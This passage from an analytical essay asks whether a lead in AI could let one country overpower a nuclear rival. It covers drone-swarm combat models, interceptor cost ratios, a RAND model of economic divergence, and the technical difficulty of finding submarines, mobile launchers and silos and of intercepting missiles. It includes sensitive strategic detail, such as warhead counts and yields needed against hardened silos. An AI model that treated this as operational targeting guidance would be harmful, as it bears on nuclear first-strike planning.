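There may also be thresholds of quality below which greater numbers cannot compensate. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes simulations of one drone swarm defending against another. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. The result holds only for that scenario, but it casts doubt on treating quality as a single number that extra drones can always offset.

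*A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton Combat Model* also tested the square law against MANA, a more detailed combat simulation. It found cases in which the larger force's numbers did not improve its ratio of kills to losses as Lanchester's theory predicts. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes another simplification in the equations: the two forces fight in isolation, and neither gets reinforcements. The equations also leave out airfields that could be bombed, factories that could replace losses, and the possibility that either side retreats and returns with a different tactic.

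The effect of an AI lead also depends on which variable in the equations it changes. Better software can improve aim, but the gain is limited. If the rival's missiles already hit half the time, perfect aim would give the leader only twice the rival's kill rate, and the rival could cancel that with 41 per cent more drones. To get an advantage of 20 or 100 to one, the leader would have to find the enemy first, shoot from farther away or become very hard to hit. AI might help with all of those, but they usually need new hardware as well.

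### The best AI or the most factories

A country with the best AI can pursue quantity as well as quality by building cheap drones and giving them better software. RAND gives the US military roughly this advice, urging it to find uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The relevant battle is then between two swarms, one better controlled and the other perhaps larger. Under the square law, if the rival builds three times as many drones, the leader's must be more than nine times as good to win, and more than 100 times as good if the rival builds ten times as many.

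China starts with a large advantage in production. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market for small commercial drones, from which small military drones developed. American-made equivalents cost far more and often contain Chinese parts. Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while American yards build well under 1 per cent.

American military aviation has moved towards fewer, more expensive aircraft. By 2022 the US Air Force's fleet was less than half the size it had been in 1990, and its average fighter was about 30 years old, according to research cited in CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. National Defense University's *Aerial Mass for Strategic Competition* (2022) judged that a surge in aircraft production like that of the Second World War was highly unlikely.

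Civilian output somewhat overstates China's military advantage. Merchant ships can't do a destroyer's job, and hobby drones can't fly far or carry much. A robotic fighter needs jet engines, radar and missiles, which a drone company can't quickly start making. But a war over Taiwan would take place close to China's factories and thousands of miles from American ones, which would make it easier for China to replace losses.

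In the near term, cheap autonomous weapons seem to favour the country with more factories, as long as the two countries' AI is roughly as good. A six-to-nine-month AI lead leaves little time to change that by building new plants. Semiconductor factories take between two and a half and six and a half years to build, though they are among the hardest. The leader would do better if it could improve the drones it already had, or if AI and robots made building factories much faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. Burdette and colleagues think the advantage might go to whichever side reorganises its forces best, even if the other has the best algorithm. That is plausible for the kind of AI lead that exists now, but less clear for superintelligence, which might also be better at reorganising.

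### What it costs to cancel a missile

Numbers also matter in the nuclear contest, where the usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel one dollar of the other side's weapons. Much of Pimpale's case that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence rests on this ratio. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten, and the country with missiles can always add them faster than its rival can afford to defend against them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and adding missiles would become the losing strategy.

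In the example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, but Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s is that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. With a tenfold cut, the interceptor in the example would cost exactly as much as the missile.

| Assumption | Interceptor | Missile | Cost of cancelling $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
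| The leader's research and overheads become free | $3.1–5.1 million | $1 million | $3.10–5.10 |
| The leader's costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| The leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Both sides' costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |

The second row uses Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Administration, sales, legal work and similar overheads make up another 21 or 22 per cent, and production and launches make up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent to reach a factor of ten, and by about 97 or 98 per cent to reach the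 hundredfold cut in the example.

Pimpale expects production costs to fall, since they include the pay of manufacturing, quality and test engineers whose work AI could take over. Bought-in components may get cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although the camera sensor, housing and electronics inside may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, because the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales.

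The savings could be larger still in defence. Military products usually cost more than similar commercial ones, partly because of documentation and security procedures, and AI could do much of that paperwork. Defence companies also have to hire people with security clearances, who are expensive because they are scarce. An AI system would need clearing only once, however many copies the company ran. These savings don't require better robots, which could cut costs further.

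These are good reasons to expect a bigger saving than the rocket companies' accounts imply, but Pimpale doesn't quantify any of them. The other available statistic, a score for how exposed each industry is to AI, puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. Such a score may show that AI can help with a lot of the work, but not how far prices would fall.

Mass production also weakens the argument, because it spreads development costs over many units. If an interceptor costs $1 billion to develop, free research would save $10 million per interceptor on an order of 100, but only $100,000 on an order of 10,000. Pimpale's missile shield would need tens of thousands of interceptors, so research would be a much smaller part of the cost than it is at a company that launches a few rockets a year. The star tracker would get cheaper in the same way, with or without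 AI, and a rival that built missiles in large numbers would enjoy the same economies of scale.

Pimpale assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival gets equally good AI a few months later and its missiles also become ten times cheaper, the ratio returns to ten, as the last row of the table shows. The leader would therefore need to keep its cost advantage for as long as it took to build the shield, and probably afterwards, because the rival could go on adding missiles. A tenfold fall in the leader's costs alone would still matter a great deal. At a ratio of one, a country with a larger military budget could hope to outspend a nuclear rival, while at a ratio of ten it would need to be ten times richer.

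### Whether a lead could make one country 100 times richer

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report published in February 2026, examines how an early lead in AGI could produce differences in wealth on that scale. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can do any job a person can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (x), how widely they use AI (z) and how much computing hardware they have (h). Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income (y). All the gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality and each equal increase multiplies the leader's advantage by the same factor.

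The leader begins with a head start that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. From then on, as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change like this:

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy

The three λs describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap closes through imitation, leaks and investment by the follower; at −0.14, it halves about every five years. The other parameters describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, a further term limits deployment, and the technology then improves only in line with the hardware.

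The two main ways a lead can grow without limit are an intelligence explosion, which in the model means a positive λ₁, and accumulation, which can work even if the technology keeps leaking to the follower. While hardware is plentiful, deployment and quality can increase each other, and the gap grows if βρ > λ₁λ₂. If leads in quality and deployment would each decay by about 20 per cent a year on their own, the right-hand side is 0.04, so β and ρ need only be slightly above 0.2 each. When hardware runs short, the loop must go through investment: income buys hardware, which allows more deployment, and experience from deployment improves the technology, which raises income. If capital adjusts quickly, the condition for this slower loop is βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

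Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. Sytsma divided 4,000 runs equally among the four lengths of head start and two assumptions about how fast investment responds. Each run drew its uncertain values independently from chosen ranges, with every value in a range equally likely, and simulated the two economies for 20 years.

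In about 21 per cent of the runs, the follower would eventually catch up. In another 28 per cent, the gap was growing but still small after 20 years, with the leader on average only 30 per cent richer. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times richer. If the two started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades to get that far ahead.

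In this model, the length of a country's head start matters less than whether leads in AI are self-reinforcing. With a three-month head start, about 42 per cent of runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 60 per cent with a two-year head start. The share of runs that converged hardly changed.

The figure of 51 per cent is a poor guide to how likely a hundredfold gap is in the real world, because it depends so heavily on the range for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which by itself gave about five-eighths of the runs an intelligence explosion. A hundredfold gap emerged in 1,942 of those runs, or nearly four in five, but in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion, or one in 18. All but two of those 82 reached it through investment in hardware. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of an intelligence explosion, and accepted everything else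 in the model, should expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time.

The top of the range is also partly guesswork. It comes from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress would matter for the economy and that the follower could copy only three quarters of the leader's gain. If the follower could copy more, λ₁ would be smaller.

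Leads fade in the model when imitation is fast, when experience from using AI does little to improve it, or when hardware limits deployment and the leader invests too little of its extra income in more hardware. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the leader's rise but usually doesn't prevent it. The model leaves out the possibility that a follower could catch up more easily as the gap grew, because it would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that this effect would make divergence rarer and could turn an endlessly growing gap into a very large but finite one.

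Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower began to restrict the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader was five times richer. In runs without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap 93 per cent of the time. With an explosion, it worked only about 12 per cent of the time, or about 25 per cent if the follower acted early. In practice, the United States is the leader, and it restricts chip exports to China. A follower would need equally strong control over something the leader could not replace.

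The economic route is slow compared with the "mere months" in which Aschenbrenner thinks a lead could become decisive. In Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion take only three years. The model tracks income, not military power, and it leaves out alliances, other countries and the possibility that someone loses control of the AI.

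A hundredfold gap in income would nevertheless outweigh most of the objections about cost. If both countries spent the same share of their income on weapons, the leader could afford interceptors that cost ten times as much as the follower's missiles and still have most of its budget left. It could not afford them at a fivefold gap, which is when Sytsma's follower starts to react. The follower would still have its nuclear deterrent at that point, and perhaps several years to strengthen it or to threaten to use it unless the leader stopped.

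## Engineering studies: finding and destroying a nuclear arsenal

To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to find its submarines and truck-mounted missiles and break open its missile silos, all before the rival's leaders could order a launch. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that missing even one submarine could leave the rival with as many as 200 warheads.

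### How fresh the attacker's information must be

The attacker's best chance is a surprise attack in peacetime. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that most of an arsenal is then at known places: silos, ports, airfields, and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their mobile launchers. Only the submarines on patrol are hidden. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled such an attack on Russia, assigning 2,890 warheads to 799 targets. They used more than three per target on average because silos are hard to destroy.

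A rival that suspects an attack will send more submarines to sea and drive its launchers out of their garrisons. The attacker then has to hit moving targets, and the number of warheads it needs depends on how old its information is. Suppose a target moves at speed v, and a time t passes between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival. The target can be anywhere within a distance vt. If one warhead destroys it anywhere within a distance r, covering the whole circle takes at least

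N = (vt / r)²

warheads. For a submarine, pimpale puts r at 2.25 miles (3.6 km) with a one-megaton nuclear depth charge. The table assumes 5 km for a launcher, and speeds of 10 km/h for the submarine and 50 km/h for the launcher.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Warheads per submarine | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 25 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 100 |
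| 5 hours | 190 | 2,500 |

These figures are rough, and too high for launchers that have to stay on roads, but they show why knowing only roughly where a weapon is doesn't help much. AI could reduce t by analysing images faster and directing sensors to look again sooner, but it cannot reduce t below the missile's flight time unless the attacker can redirect warheads in flight. The defender can also increase the number of warheads needed. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples that number, and every convincing decoy requires another full set.

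### Why submarines are hard to find

Radar is almost useless under water because seawater absorbs radio waves. Sound travels much farther, so navies mostly listen.

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. The undersea-warfare specialist Tom Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites Chinese estimates of how far away a slow submarine could be detected in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap that Chinese submarines can use to reach the Pacific. The estimated range is 5 to 63 km for a long American listening array on the seabed, depending on the conditions and the method, and only 1 to 6 km for an array towed behind a ship. Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range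 of acoustic detection in most of the areas it examined.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at about 50 to 100 km. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it can stay out of range.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. A magnetometer can detect this from about 1 km away, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Some people claim a range of 6 km for new quantum magnetometers, but the signal there would be 216 times weaker than at 1 km. Even that range is tiny compared with an ocean, so magnetometers are better for confirming the presence of a suspected submarine than for finding one.

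Satellites could search much larger areas. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into one sharp image, works at night and through cloud. It cannot detect the submarine itself, but it can sometimes detect the wake where the wake reaches the surface. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep, and Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation study in which either condition sharply reduced the chance of detection, as did strong wind.

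Lidar uses laser pulses instead of radio waves because some colours of light can penetrate seawater. According to pimpale, it can detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and China is working on reaching 500. Cloud blocks the pulses, and it covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. A satellite would also need a powerful laser. Stefanick calculates that it would take about 2 kilowatts to put three pulses on a submarine directly below the satellite's path. By similar arithmetic, doing the same anywhere in a strip 20 km wide would take roughly 190 kilowatts, whereas laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts.

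Underwater drones could get close enough for short-range sensors to work, but they have trouble keeping up with a submarine. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system that could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. At that speed it could follow a submarine for about 12 days, but submarines stay at sea for months. Drones could take turns, but the next one would have to be near wherever the submarine had gone. If drones can signal to each other over 10 km, it would take about 100,000 drones to keep one within reach everywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean.

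### What AI could add

The most plausible use of AI is to combine weak evidence from many sensors. Suppose a sensor scans 3 million square kilometres and wrongly reports a submarine in one square kilometre out of every 10,000. Each complete scan then produces 300 false contacts. If a second sensor makes equally frequent but unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly report a submarine in the same square kilometre only about once in 33 scans. However, requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real submarines. If each detects a submarine half the time, the two together detect it only a quarter of the time.

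Combining two sensors also loses most of its benefit if their mistakes are related, as when both register the same decoy as a real target. Better algorithms can help with faint signals by comparing the sensors' raw data before it is reduced to a yes-or-no detection. But all that data has to travel from the middle of an ocean to a computer, and the enemy may jam the link or cut the cable.

Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. He adds that neural networks have worked best on sonar when engineers combined them with knowledge of ocean physics, and that they still do worse as the signal gets fainter. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI processing of passive sonar, and found that only the AI processing could improve detection.

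Stefanick illustrates how slow a conventional search would be by imagining ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of Chinese or Russian home waters. He generously assumes that the hunters detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms, meet no resistance, and know which fifth of the area each target is in. Two hunters moving at 10 km/h sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they need 63 days to cover one target's zone. Because the target can move into water they have already searched, the chance of having found it after t days is about 1 − e^(−t/63). That chance reaches 95 per cent after roughly 180 days, which gives a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of having found all five. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent.

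Satellites would make this search much faster if they could detect submarines reliably. One satellite moving at 25,000 km/h and scanning a strip 20 km wide covers 500,000 square kilometres an hour, or 250 times as much as all ten hunters together. But a slow, deep submarine may leave almost nothing for a satellite to detect.

### Four years or more than twenty

pimpale thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could nevertheless build a system for finding submarines in two to four years. It would consist of radar and lidar satellites, better sonar and magnetic sensors, and fleets of underwater drones to follow up. Most of the improvements would be in software, where AI is strongest. The attacker could wait for a clear day to use its lidar, and might hide the whole effort by building radar into a communications constellation such as Starlink. A new class of submarine would take the rival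 at least five to seven years, even with very good AI. And the attacker might not have to find every submarine if its missile defences could stop what the others launched.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond". Much of his argument is that new sensors help the side protecting submarines more than the side hunting them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in "bastions", defended waters near home, where the defender can connect its sensors to shore by cable, cover them with aircraft and learn the local background noise. A hunter that spends weeks searching a bastion is likely to come within range of some of these sensors. If it finds and follows a missile submarine, the submarine can lead it past one of the defender's arrays, which Cold War analysts called "delousing".

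Decoys can be simple. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough, and a Russian design bureau is advertising an underwater drone that imitates a submarine. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also argue that the technologies that might expose nuclear forces could help protect them through deception and better communication and warning.

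Stefanick and pimpale disagree largely because they assume different things about the rival. Stefanick expects sensors to improve in parallel in the United States, China and Russia. pimpale accepts that he may be right in that case, but argues that an AI lead could put one side many years ahead. This is a fair objection to a forecast that assumes rough equality, but several of Stefanick's obstacles don't depend on that assumption. Clouds would still block lasers, magnetic signals would still fade with the cube of distance, and a country far behind in AI could still play recordings under water.

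By pimpale's estimate, the system might take two to four years to build, but pimpale gives no probability that it would detect a slow submarine 300 metres down, whichever sensors it combined. The most radical suggestion is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in large numbers and no shielding can stop. But existing detectors can be enormous (one in Japan contains 50,000 tons of water), and pimpale says nobody knows whether the quantum effect that might make them small enough is physically possible.

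Longer-range forecasts are less favorable to submarines. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and concluded that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". If AI compressed those 30 years of research into three, that could happen much sooner, though building and deploying the sensors would still take time.

It also matters which country leads in AGI. American submarines hide in an area at least ten times as large as the Chinese and Russian bastions, so China would have to search whole oceans. The United States would have a smaller area to search, but a defended one. Chinese naval officers worry about American undersea surveillance. The articles that Erickson (2025) summarises call for equipment to destroy or disrupt its sensors in space, at sea and under water, because losing enough of them could disable the whole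 system. China is also planning its own five-layer sensor network, according to Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*.

### The Cold War window

Submarines have been vulnerable before. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was much better at tracking Soviet missile submarines than most people realise. Winter-Levy, who recounts their work on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says this was partly because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and partly because they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

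American microphones on the seabed could detect Soviet submarines far from home, because a layer of deep water carries sound for hundreds of miles. Aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down their positions. When longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay near home, the Americans followed them in and tapped Soviet undersea cables. Stefanick quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying of the Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

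This is good evidence that a technical lead can give a temporary advantage and that the side being tracked may be slow to respond, but weaker evidence that a lead can disarm a major power. Winter-Levy says the American advantage never went that far. That advantage also depended on a large fleet, not only on better technology. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, compared with 50 in its whole navy in 2022.

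Stefanick thinks the old advantage in quietness is very unlikely to return. As early as 2018, a retired senior naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. To open a window of vulnerability, AI would therefore have to provide a new way to detect the submarines or a way to follow each one from port unnoticed.

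### Finding launchers on land

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. They are large trucks, and commercial radar satellites can already image moving objects of that size. The United States has no mobile launchers for its intercontinental missiles, so China would not need to find any in an attack on it.

AI is well suited to this search. Winter-Levy says the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. The country also has plenty of pictures of Chinese launchers, which China displays in parades, and could use them to train image-recognition software. The Pentagon has been working on this for years. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles* describes an effort to track launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

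Radar satellites now pass over a given place roughly every half hour. In that time, a launcher that can drive at 50 km/h could move anywhere within an area of about 2,000 square kilometres. Cutting the gap to five minutes would shrink the search area 36-fold, to about 55 square kilometres. pimpale notes that a constellation with continuous coverage needs no AI breakthrough, and that the United States plans to start launching one in 2028.

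But launcher crews know when satellites are coming. Thomas MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. A well-run force can wait in shelters while a satellite passes overhead and move in between. This stops working when the gaps between satellites approach zero, so the defender then needs other methods. pimpale, drawing partly on MacDonald's later work, describes how the contest might go:

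- The defender covers stretches of road with metal mesh, which blocks radar in the same way as the mesh in a microwave oven's door. The attacker uses ordinary cameras, which can see through the holes.
- The defender adds opaque cloth. The attacker launches satellites with lasers that detect exhaust fumes leaking out of the tunnel.
- The defender seals the tunnel and filters the exhaust, or runs the launchers on electricity. By this stage it has a large, expensive set of fixed tunnels, which an attacker can bombard.

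The defender can also hide launchers in deep valleys, jam the radar, or send out decoy trucks. Lalwani adds that launchers can move at night or under heavy cloud, which hides them from cameras but not from radar. In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites. That would be highly provocative, but even a few gaps in coverage might let the launchers escape.

Mesh and cloth take weeks or months to put up, while a satellite constellation takes at least a year or two to build and is hard to conceal. An attentive defender should therefore be able to finish its first tunnels before the attacker can track its launchers continuously. The danger is greatest if the attacker disguises its satellites or the defender puts off the work. Sealed tunnels are a bigger problem, because a country with a large AI lead might develop the exhaust sensors before its rival could finish digging.

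States may react long before anyone can track every launcher. Government Executive (2018) reports that a series of RAND workshops concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data on missile locations might make a state feel much less secure. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and warned that states whose missiles were targeted might respond by building more nuclear weapons.

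### Silos and the race against warning

Satellites photographed missile silos long ago, so their locations are known. Silos are hardened with concrete and steel, but accurate missiles have made that protection much less effective. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better accuracy has undercut hardening in the same way that better sensors have undercut concealment.

The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs a warhead one-eighth as powerful. According to pimpale, a missile that lands within 50 metres of a hardened silo half the time needs a warhead of only 5 kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. With an accuracy of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. Lieber and Press note that several countries already have short- and medium-range missiles accurate to 50 metres,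 but no intercontinental missiles that accurate.

Smaller warheads would also kill fewer people. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads estimated between 2.2 and 14.9 million deaths from radioactive fallout. pimpale thinks tiny, accurate warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which might make an attack easier for a government to contemplate. Keeping the toll that low would require equally careful attacks on other targets. The same study estimated that the blasts at bomber bases, which are closer to cities, would kill another 4.2 to 6.7 million people.

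Destroying silos doesn't depend on AI, though AI could improve guidance software. In 1983 a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

The best response for a country whose arsenal is under attack is to fire before the warheads land, which is called "launch on warning". An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and satellites detect the heat of its launch almost at once. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information about a massive attack crossing its border, and a Chinese military document also allows a launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. The United States permits launch on warning too, though officials have said they would wait for a confirmed explosion.

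An attacker can try to strike before the enemy responds by firing missiles from submarines near its coast. On a low, flat path, these missiles can reach even targets 3,000 km inland in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. pimpale calls this the part of a first strike that depends least on AI, although hacking or jamming the command network could slow the response further.

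Moving that many submarines and bombers into position would take months of preparation, and if the plan leaked, the rival would hide its own submarines and launchers. The rival can also shorten its decision time, at the risk of starting a war over a false alarm, or build more weapons. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to 600 warheads in 2025 and could reach 1,000 by 2030.

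### Machines that plan deception

So far, AI has mostly been helping the side that searches. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal argue in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) that AI may be at least as useful to the side that hides. They propose "fog of war machines", which the essay's original version in War on the Rocks defines as "automated deception planners". Such a system would estimate what the enemy can see and is likely to conclude, then choose the movements, decoys and false signals that would confuse it most. For a missile force, the system might decide which of 50 identical trucks should leave which shelters before the next satellite pass.

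Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes how armed forces are rapidly developing generative AI for battlefield deception, including fake text and voice messages.

RAND's 2026 report on AI and future warfare, which Geist co-wrote, takes the idea further. According to ScienceBlog, the report argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", a computer science term for problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If this difficulty protected hidden weapons, even a superintelligence would have trouble finding them.

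The difficulty is in working out which sightings belong to the same object. Suppose two satellite images each show ten similar trucks. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one with those in the other. With a third image, there are about 13 trillion. A computer can find the best match between two images without trying every possibility, but for three or more images the general problem is NP-hard.

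NP-hardness gives real hiders much less protection than it seems to, because it concerns exact solutions to the worst cases. A truck cannot travel 300 km in five minutes, so tracking software can throw out nearly all the possible matches and often get a very good answer from the rest. Russia and China also have a limited number of launchers. A deception planner could try to create the worst cases deliberately, but would need to know a lot about the enemy's sensors and have enough trucks to carry out the plan.

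Denying an attacker information protects an arsenal much better than making the attacker's calculations harder. Suppose a launcher and a decoy that looks identical enter a tunnel, and both come out an hour later. If the attacker's sensors can't tell them apart, no amount of computing will show which one carries the missile. The attacker has to destroy both or find a sensor that can distinguish them, perhaps by their weight or heat. If the attacker finds one, the defender has to build a better decoy, and each additional type of sensor makes that more expensive.

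For the same reason, simple physical deception is probably safer than clever tricks against the enemy's software. A separate RAND study of patterns designed to make AI overlook an object found that they were hard to use outside the laboratory, because they required so much knowledge of the target system, and that they were even less effective against several kinds of sensor combined. Cheaper, more practical methods often worked better. This is encouraging for a country that is behind in AI, since it can put up nets and build dummy trucks without knowing how its rival's software works.

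## Engineering studies: blocking nuclear retaliation and being sure of success

A disarming strike that missed a few nuclear weapons could still succeed if the attacker shot down the surviving missiles after launch or blocked the order to launch them.

### Shooting down missiles

An intercontinental missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 km to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, describes three phases of flight in which a defender can try to stop one. During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the engines are burning and the warhead is still attached to a large, bright rocket. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase, when it falls through the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute, so interceptors have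 to be very close to whatever they protect.

The United States currently defends its territory against these missiles only in midcourse. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists 44 interceptors in Alaska and California as of 2021, each of which must hit a warhead to destroy it. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours missile defence, describes this protection as extremely limited against advanced Chinese and Russian missiles.

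Decoys are a large part of the problem. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. It can also explode a nuclear weapon on the way. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, and radars would have trouble tracking anything inside or behind it.

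A defender that can't tell warheads from decoys has to shoot at everything and soon runs out of interceptors, which strategists call saturation. If the United States fired two interceptors at each suspicious object, 44 interceptors would be enough for 22 objects. Two missiles could release that many if each carried one warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons.

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 gives some idea of how well a good defence performs in practice. About half of Iran's 120 or so ballistic missiles failed without being intercepted. The American Physical Society group estimates that Israel and its allies, who had advance warning, shot down roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. That was enough to protect air bases from conventional explosives, but it would have been a failure if the 12 to 24 missiles that got through had carried nuclear warheads to cities. Israel's task was also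 easier than stopping intercontinental missiles, because their warheads are more than twice as fast and many of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are ineffective.

Winter-Levy's 80,000 Hours interview with the former White House official Nikita Lalwani covers each part of a first strike. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design lighter interceptors. But the software would need data on the other side's decoys, which a rival can hide or corrupt by staging misleading missile tests. Even a better algorithm couldn't tell a warhead from a perfectly disguised balloon, just as it couldn't tell a real truck from a perfect dummy.

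### The figure of 1,600 interceptors

Intercepting missiles in the boost phase avoids most of the decoys, but the defender has very little time. Interceptors on land or at sea are often too far away. An interceptor in orbit can pass directly over the launch site, but it moves out of range within minutes, so the defender needs a great many of them to always have one in range.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum essay, cites the American Physical Society study's estimate that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 space interceptors. The solid-fuel missile burns for only about 170 seconds. The physicists assume that satellites detect the launch after 30 seconds, computers need another 15 to work out where the missile is going, and the interceptor must hit it by second 165, which leaves 120 seconds for the interception.

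The interceptor has a top speed of 4 km/s, and accelerating to that speed costs it the equivalent of about 20 seconds. Its reach is therefore roughly

d = 4 × (t − 20) km

where t is the time available in seconds. With 120 seconds, d is 400 km. The area that one interceptor can cover grows with the square of d, so the number needed to cover the Earth shrinks with the square of d. If officers take 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the reach falls to 280 km and the number needed roughly doubles. The physicists' more detailed calculation gives 3,600.

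| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

"Reliably" is too strong for any of these numbers. They are based on the assumptions that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and Alaska and some northern cities would still be undefended.

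AI would not save much here. If software eliminated the 15 seconds of calculation, the reach would grow to 460 km and the number required would fall by a quarter, to about 1,200. Firing automatically saves more, but a government could choose to do that without advanced AI.

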